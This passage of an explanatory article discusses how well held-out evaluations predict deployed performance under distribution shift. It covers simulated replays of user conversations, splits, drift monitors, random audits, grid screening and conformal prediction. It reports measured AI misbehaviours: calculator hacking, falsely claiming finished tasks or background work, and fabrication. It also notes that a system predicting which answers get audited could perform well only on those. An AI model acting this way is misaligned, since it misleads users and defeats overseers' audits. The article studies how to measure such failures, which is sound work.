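Past conversations do not include uses that begin later. If a new model can manage a user's bank account, people will ask it to, and no earlier conversation will show how it responds. World events and new connected software can also change what people ask for. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to sudden jumps in what a model can do. The four models in the study were released within about seven months of each other, and for GPT-5.4 the comparison covers only days 7 to 21 after release.

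Users also adapt to the model they are using, which is a small-scale case of performative prediction. The simulation replaces only one answer, so it cannot show whether a more persuasive model would lead people to ask for different things later in the conversation. Early trials with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but they could not reproduce months of changing habits. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over a single model's period of use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions. The team suggests using only the most recent traffic in future.

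The third gap is rare events. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but with very heavy use it could still happen every day. A sample with no failures therefore sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. Developers still need prompts designed to provoke rare and serious failures, even though such prompts are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use.

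### A test with old public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

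The public conversations were still informative, although they were two to three years old, many were very short, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts based on them were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The public-data forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in tests using the public data at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations took place long before that model existed.

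Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. For 11 of these models, they compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, so the old conversations may contain information about serious risks. But the researchers also consider another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as making things up.

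Forecasts from the public data were least accurate where people's use of AI had changed most. Errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work on it in the background. WildChat dates from a time when people mostly used these models to chat, so it contains few conversations in which such behaviours could occur.

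## Evidence that can be added to a held-out score

Splitting the old WildChat conversations differently would not have shown how models behave as agents. To judge whether a held-out score will last, developers need to know how the data relate to the planned use and how well the model performs, both across changes already recorded in the data and on cases that arrive after release.

### Arguments about how the data relate to the use

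Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from validity theory, which psychologists use to work out what must be true for a test score to support a conclusion about the test-taker. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and list conditions under which it would follow from the score. They then collect evidence for and against each condition and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

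The courier's analysts might first conclude that about 3 percent of next year's predictions will be wrong. This requires next year's deliveries to resemble those from March to October in every way that affects the model's errors. Next year also includes November to February, when deliveries may differ, so the analysts could narrow the conclusion to "about 3 percent will be wrong from March to October, if routes and staffing stay much the same". Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly narrow the usual conclusion about ImageNet from models' accuracy to their ranking, which changes less on other collections of photographs.

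A poor held-out score needs the same scrutiny as a good one. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers entered 160 models that used interviews with more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes such as 15-year-olds' school grades. The best score for grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers could only conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable if the models were diverse enough, the sample was large enough and the survey measured the relevant facts.

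The procedure organises evidence but doesn't produce any, and a condition that nobody lists goes unchecked. For example, Google's engineers would have had to write down in 2008 that "the search engine will not start suggesting flu-related searches". A written list still makes it easier for others to notice what is missing. Mukundan and colleagues want institutions to produce such a document when they use models to make important decisions about people. It would include evidence that holds for the people, periods and working practices in question, and specify what follows if that evidence fails, such as a narrower permitted use.

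Safety engineers often define an operating environment, meaning the conditions in which a system is meant to run. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, part of a guide for robots and autonomous systems, calls for training data that cover every operating scenario in that environment. The university's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence from testing or analysis for all the same scenarios, with test data separate from the training data.

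Covering every scenario can require sampling rare ones more often than they occur. A random sample of 1,500 deliveries might include only 20 in snow, too few to measure the error there. If the courier collects several hundred deliveries in each kind of weather, it can measure the error in each and calculate the overall error for any mix of weather. Suppose the error is 2 percent in dry weather, 4 percent in rain and 30 percent in snow. If 20 percent of deliveries are in rain and 10 percent in snow, the overall error is 5.2 percent. If the share in snow doubles and the share in rain stays the same, the overall error rises to 8 percent.

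The company still has to guess next year's weather and assume that the error for each kind of weather stays the same. Its list of scenarios may also be incomplete. The University of York guidance acknowledges that engineers find it hard to specify and verify their assumptions about the environment.

### What European law will require

The current text of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible, in view of the system's intended purpose. Developers must account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as that purpose requires. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and identify gaps that prevent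 compliance. When they look for biases, they must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, the situation that research on performative prediction describes.

Article 10 contains no numerical test for "sufficiently representative" and no period for which the data must stay representative. A developer could comply by arguing carefully that the data represent today's users and still have little evidence about use in ten years.

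These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products. Developers who follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the law, so a standard on data could give the phrase a more definite meaning. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard published for high-risk systems was on quality management.

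### Splits that imitate use

A developer can also get more evidence from the existing record by splitting it differently. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, recommends deciding what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a device or a hospital, before choosing the split. If a model will examine the eyes of new patients, for example, each patient's two eyes should go into the same set. Repeating a random split many times makes the result depend less on one arbitrary division, but it doesn't fix the mistake of splitting by eye instead of by patient.

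In a chronological split, developers test the model on records newer than its training data, as the Wild-Time researchers did. *Application of predictive machine learning in pen & paper RPG game design* (2025) uses this split for monsters in the role-playing game Pathfinder, training on earlier rulebooks and testing on the most recent monsters. A random split can cause leakage here because designers often base new monsters on existing ones. In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) used the first six months of artificial bank records to develop fraud-detection rules, the seventh month to choose among them, and the eighth for the final test.

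A blocked split puts each group of similar cases entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a paper by staff of a materials software company, notes that scientists searching for new materials tend to measure many small variations on a few successful ones, so a random split mostly tests whether a model can interpolate between similar materials. The company therefore groups similar materials and leaves out one group at a time. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) uses a similar split for molecules, grouping them by scaffold, their core structure.

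Leave-one-site-out testing holds out data by location. With records from five hospitals, for example, developers train a model on data from four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site.

| Split | What goes into the test set | Change it tests | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | The newest records | Change during the recorded period | A feature that the company adds later |
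| Blocked | Whole groups of similar cases | A move from some recorded groups to another | A group unlike any in the record |
| Leave-one-site-out | All records from one site | Differences between the recorded sites | A later change at every site |

All three depend on the coming change resembling a difference already in the record. Google's flu engineers split their data chronologically and held out the 2007–08 season, but that season came before the changes to the search engine.

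There can also be very few useful comparisons. Suppose the courier has eight years of records and wants to know how a model trained on one year will do five years later. It can train on year 1 and test on year 6, then do the same with years 2 and 7 and years 3 and 8. All three comparisons span years 4 and 5, so a single lasting change in those years would affect all of them. The company has no comparison for a ten-year gap. Wild-Time likewise could measure ageing only over the years in its archives.

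*Model validation in machine learning* notes that the same problem makes leave-one-site-out results very uncertain when there are few sites. Suppose developers test one finished model at five hospitals picked at random from a large group. The model then has a one-in-six chance of performing worse at a sixth randomly picked hospital than at any of the five. The developers would need to test at 19 hospitals to reduce that chance to 5 percent. Testing on thousands of extra patients at the first five would make those five results more precise but leave the chance at one in six.

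A demanding split can also underestimate how well a model will perform. If the courier will keep serving the same towns, it has no reason to hold out one town at a time, and the resulting score would be too low.

### Testing whether new data look like old

After release, developers can check whether incoming cases differ from the training data, a change researchers call drift. They might compare this week's average parcel weight with last year's, or train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes sudden drift, in which one distribution replaces another at once, from incremental drift, in which the distribution changes continuously.

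*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank shares, cites a result showing that looking for drift in unlabelled data amounts to testing whether the data depend on time. Methods that can detect any such dependence exist under broad conditions, and Ryabko's theorem on telling processes apart shows that some conditions are necessary.

A detected change in the inputs may not affect how well the model predicts. If the courier wins a customer who ships unusually heavy boxes, package weights will shift, but the model may predict those deliveries just as well. A company that investigates every such alarm may eventually start ignoring them.

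More seriously, tests on inputs cannot detect a change in the outcomes alone, as in the example of the cats and dogs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a short proof. Anything a monitor calculates from the inputs alone is a function of those inputs, so if their distribution hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of the calculated quantity, however different the outcomes have become. When the researchers simulated this kind of shift in two applications, none of their measures changed.

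The proof also covers a fixed model's confidence, because the model calculates it from the same inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proves a similar result for a separate program that estimates how wrong each prediction is likely to be. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of those estimates can detect the change better than chance.

Monitors need some true outcomes, and a small number is often too few. *Available Guardrails* tested a monitor on a system that sorts users' requests by topic. The test simulated a shift by turning some of the system's confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. The monitor received the right answer for 5 percent of requests and checked for a change at 40 checkpoints. It detected a 2.5 percent shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3 percent of cases.

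Small rises in an error rate are hard to detect because they require many checked cases. Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent. Even if developers knew the old rate exactly and tested only once, they would need about 540 checked cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they check one request in twenty, collecting those cases takes nearly 11,000 requests. Testing repeatedly makes detection harder, because each test is another chance for a false alarm and the threshold has to be stricter.

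### Random audits of live cases

How developers choose the cases to check matters as much as how many they check. If staff check only cases that customers complain about, the error rate among those cases is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest. Choosing at random from all the cases in a period makes the checked cases a fair sample of that period.

Suppose a water company uses a model to read meters from photographs that customers send in, and 40,000 photographs arrive in June. The company picks 300 at random, and staff read those meters themselves. If the model was right on all 300, the company can be 95 percent confident, by the 3/n rule, that the model's error rate for June is below 1 percent, or fewer than 400 wrong readings.

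This guarantee requires no assumptions about the photographs. They can be related to one another or unlike the training data, and those from late June can differ from those from early June. The 40,000 readings are fixed, and the company's random selection of 300 is the only source of chance in the calculation.

In July, a quarter of the photographs show a new type of meter, and the model misreads one in five of these. Even if it makes no mistakes on the old type, its error rate is now 5 percent, or 2,000 wrong readings in a month with 40,000 photographs. The June result is still correct for June.

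A new audit would find the problem quickly, but only after it had caused some harm. If staff check ten random photographs a day, they have a 64 percent chance of finding an error within two days and a 97 percent chance within a week. By then, about 450 customers will have received a wrong reading. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is meant to predict problems in advance, but it relies on the assumption that people will keep asking for similar things.

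An audit also requires accurate checks. Staff who see the model's reading before they look at the photograph may just agree with it. The choice of cases must be unpredictable too, since a system that could predict which answers people would check could do well on those and badly on the rest. An audit also measures average performance, and one that covers 300 cases will usually miss an error that occurs once in 10,000, even if that error matters most.

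Sometimes there is no true outcome to look up. As Mukundan and colleagues note, employers mainly see the performance of the people they hire. To audit a hiring model's rejections, an employer would have to hire some rejected applicants at random and wait to see how they perform.

### An audit for power grids

Operators of power grids need to know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. A full answer requires a separate simulation for each possible outage, hundreds or thousands of them whenever the generators' settings change. Operators therefore use a fast approximate formula to decide which outages they can skip. Manoharan (2026), in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, adds a random audit to this procedure:

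1. The fast formula gives every possible outage a danger score.
2. The program picks outages at random and simulates them in full.
3. Starting from the strictest cut-off score, it loosens the cut-off step by step. It stops when the audited outages no longer show, with 90 percent confidence, that at most 15 percent of outages below the cut-off would overload a line.
4. It simulates every outage above the final cut-off and skips the unaudited ones below it.

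If the formula is poor, the audit finds overloads among the low-scoring outages, so the cut-off stays strict and the program has to simulate more of them. A poor formula therefore increases computing time but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

Manoharan tested the method on three public model grids. The table gives results for the largest, with 1,354 connection points, after conditions had shifted:

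| How the program chose which outages to skip | Skipped outages that would overload a line | Outages simulated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Fast formula alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Fast formula with a 10 percent safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cut-off calibrated on past data | 67.1% | Under 1% |
| Random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The cut-off calibrated on past data had passed the equivalent of a held-out test when low scores still indicated low danger. Under heavier load, the same scores accompanied far more overloads.

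In another experiment, Manoharan replaced the usual way of setting the generators with a program that minimised cost and ignored outages. The share of dangerous outages rose from 30 to 61 percent. A cut-off calibrated under the old settings let through 16.6 percent, slightly over the limit. The audit reduced this to 4.3 percent but required simulating 84 percent of the outages, so it saved very little work.

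The guarantee covers one window, a group of outages that the program audits together, and the program must repeat the audit for each new window. At 90 percent confidence, up to one window in ten may exceed the limit. In simulations with the smallest grid, 5.8 percent did. To be 90 percent confident that none of 100 windows exceeds the limit, an operator needs 99.9 percent confidence in each. If the audit finds no overloads and its size is fixed, this raises the minimum number of audited outages below the cut-off from 15 to 43.

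Even a window that meets the limit can contain dangerous outages that nobody has simulated. Manoharan therefore presents the method as a way to save work where some risk is acceptable, and suggests always simulating the outages with the worst consequences. The method also has the unusual advantage that a computer can work out the true answer for any outage in milliseconds.

### Carrying an old guarantee over to new data

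When new outcomes are slow or expensive to collect, developers may try to adapt a guarantee they already have. One popular source is conformal prediction, which turns a single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability.

Suppose the courier predicts delivery times and has 99 held-out deliveries. It sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 40 minutes. If the next delivery is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is then a 90 percent chance that the error is at most 40 minutes, so the courier can quote each predicted time plus or minus 40 minutes. This works for any model, but a bad model produces a wider range.

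The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a January delivery after 99 summer ones is not exchangeable with them, because it is more likely than the others to have the largest error.

If only the inputs have changed, the company can restore the guarantee by reweighting the old cases. Suppose snow fell on 10 percent of the old deliveries and will fall on 30 percent of the new ones. Each old delivery in snow then counts three times, and each of the others counts about 0.78 times (70/90). Manoharan points out that this requires developers to know or estimate how much more common each kind of case has become. If snow actually falls on half of the new deliveries, the weights are wrong and the guarantee does not hold. Reweighting also cannot account for snow if the old data contain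 no deliveries in snow.

*Available Guardrails* shows how much the accuracy of the weights matters. Its request-sorting system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the target is 90 percent accuracy on the requests it answers. When 30 percent of requests fell outside all its categories, accuracy with the old threshold was 75.3 percent. Reweighting with the true proportions raised accuracy to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7 percent of requests, but accuracy was 86.7 percent, below the target.

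Another approach, adaptive conformal inference, needs no weights. It adjusts the range after each outcome, widening it when misses are too common, which keeps the long-run rate of misses near the target. It needs a steady supply of outcomes, and it can't make up for scores that contain no information. When Manoharan used it to set the cut-off on the largest grid, about half of the skipped outages would still have overloaded a line. Under heavy load, the fast formula had given 97 percent of dangerous outages a score that indicated no overload, so no cut-off could separate them from the safe ones.

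Collecting more validation data from before a shift does not make a performance guarantee more robust to that shift. Pande and Zeng approved a set of fraud rules only if the lower confidence bound on its performance met a required minimum. With 15,000 validation records and no shift, none of the 2,887 approved sets fell below the minimum on new data. In a separate experiment, performance signals were weaker in some of the test data than in the validation data. Doubling the number of validation records there increased the share of cases with an approved set by 17.1 percentage points, but it also increased the share of approved sets that failed, by 3.1 points on average. This is probably because a larger sample narrows the confidence margin, so sets that perform only slightly above the minimum are approved, and a small shift is enough to make them fail.

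Reweighting cannot help when only the outcomes have changed. In *Available Guardrails*, recalibrating on new outcomes after a 5 percent shift of this kind brought the system back to 91.3 percent correct, but the system answered only about half of the requests. After a 10 percent shift, no confidence threshold met the target with enough certainty, so the system stopped answering.
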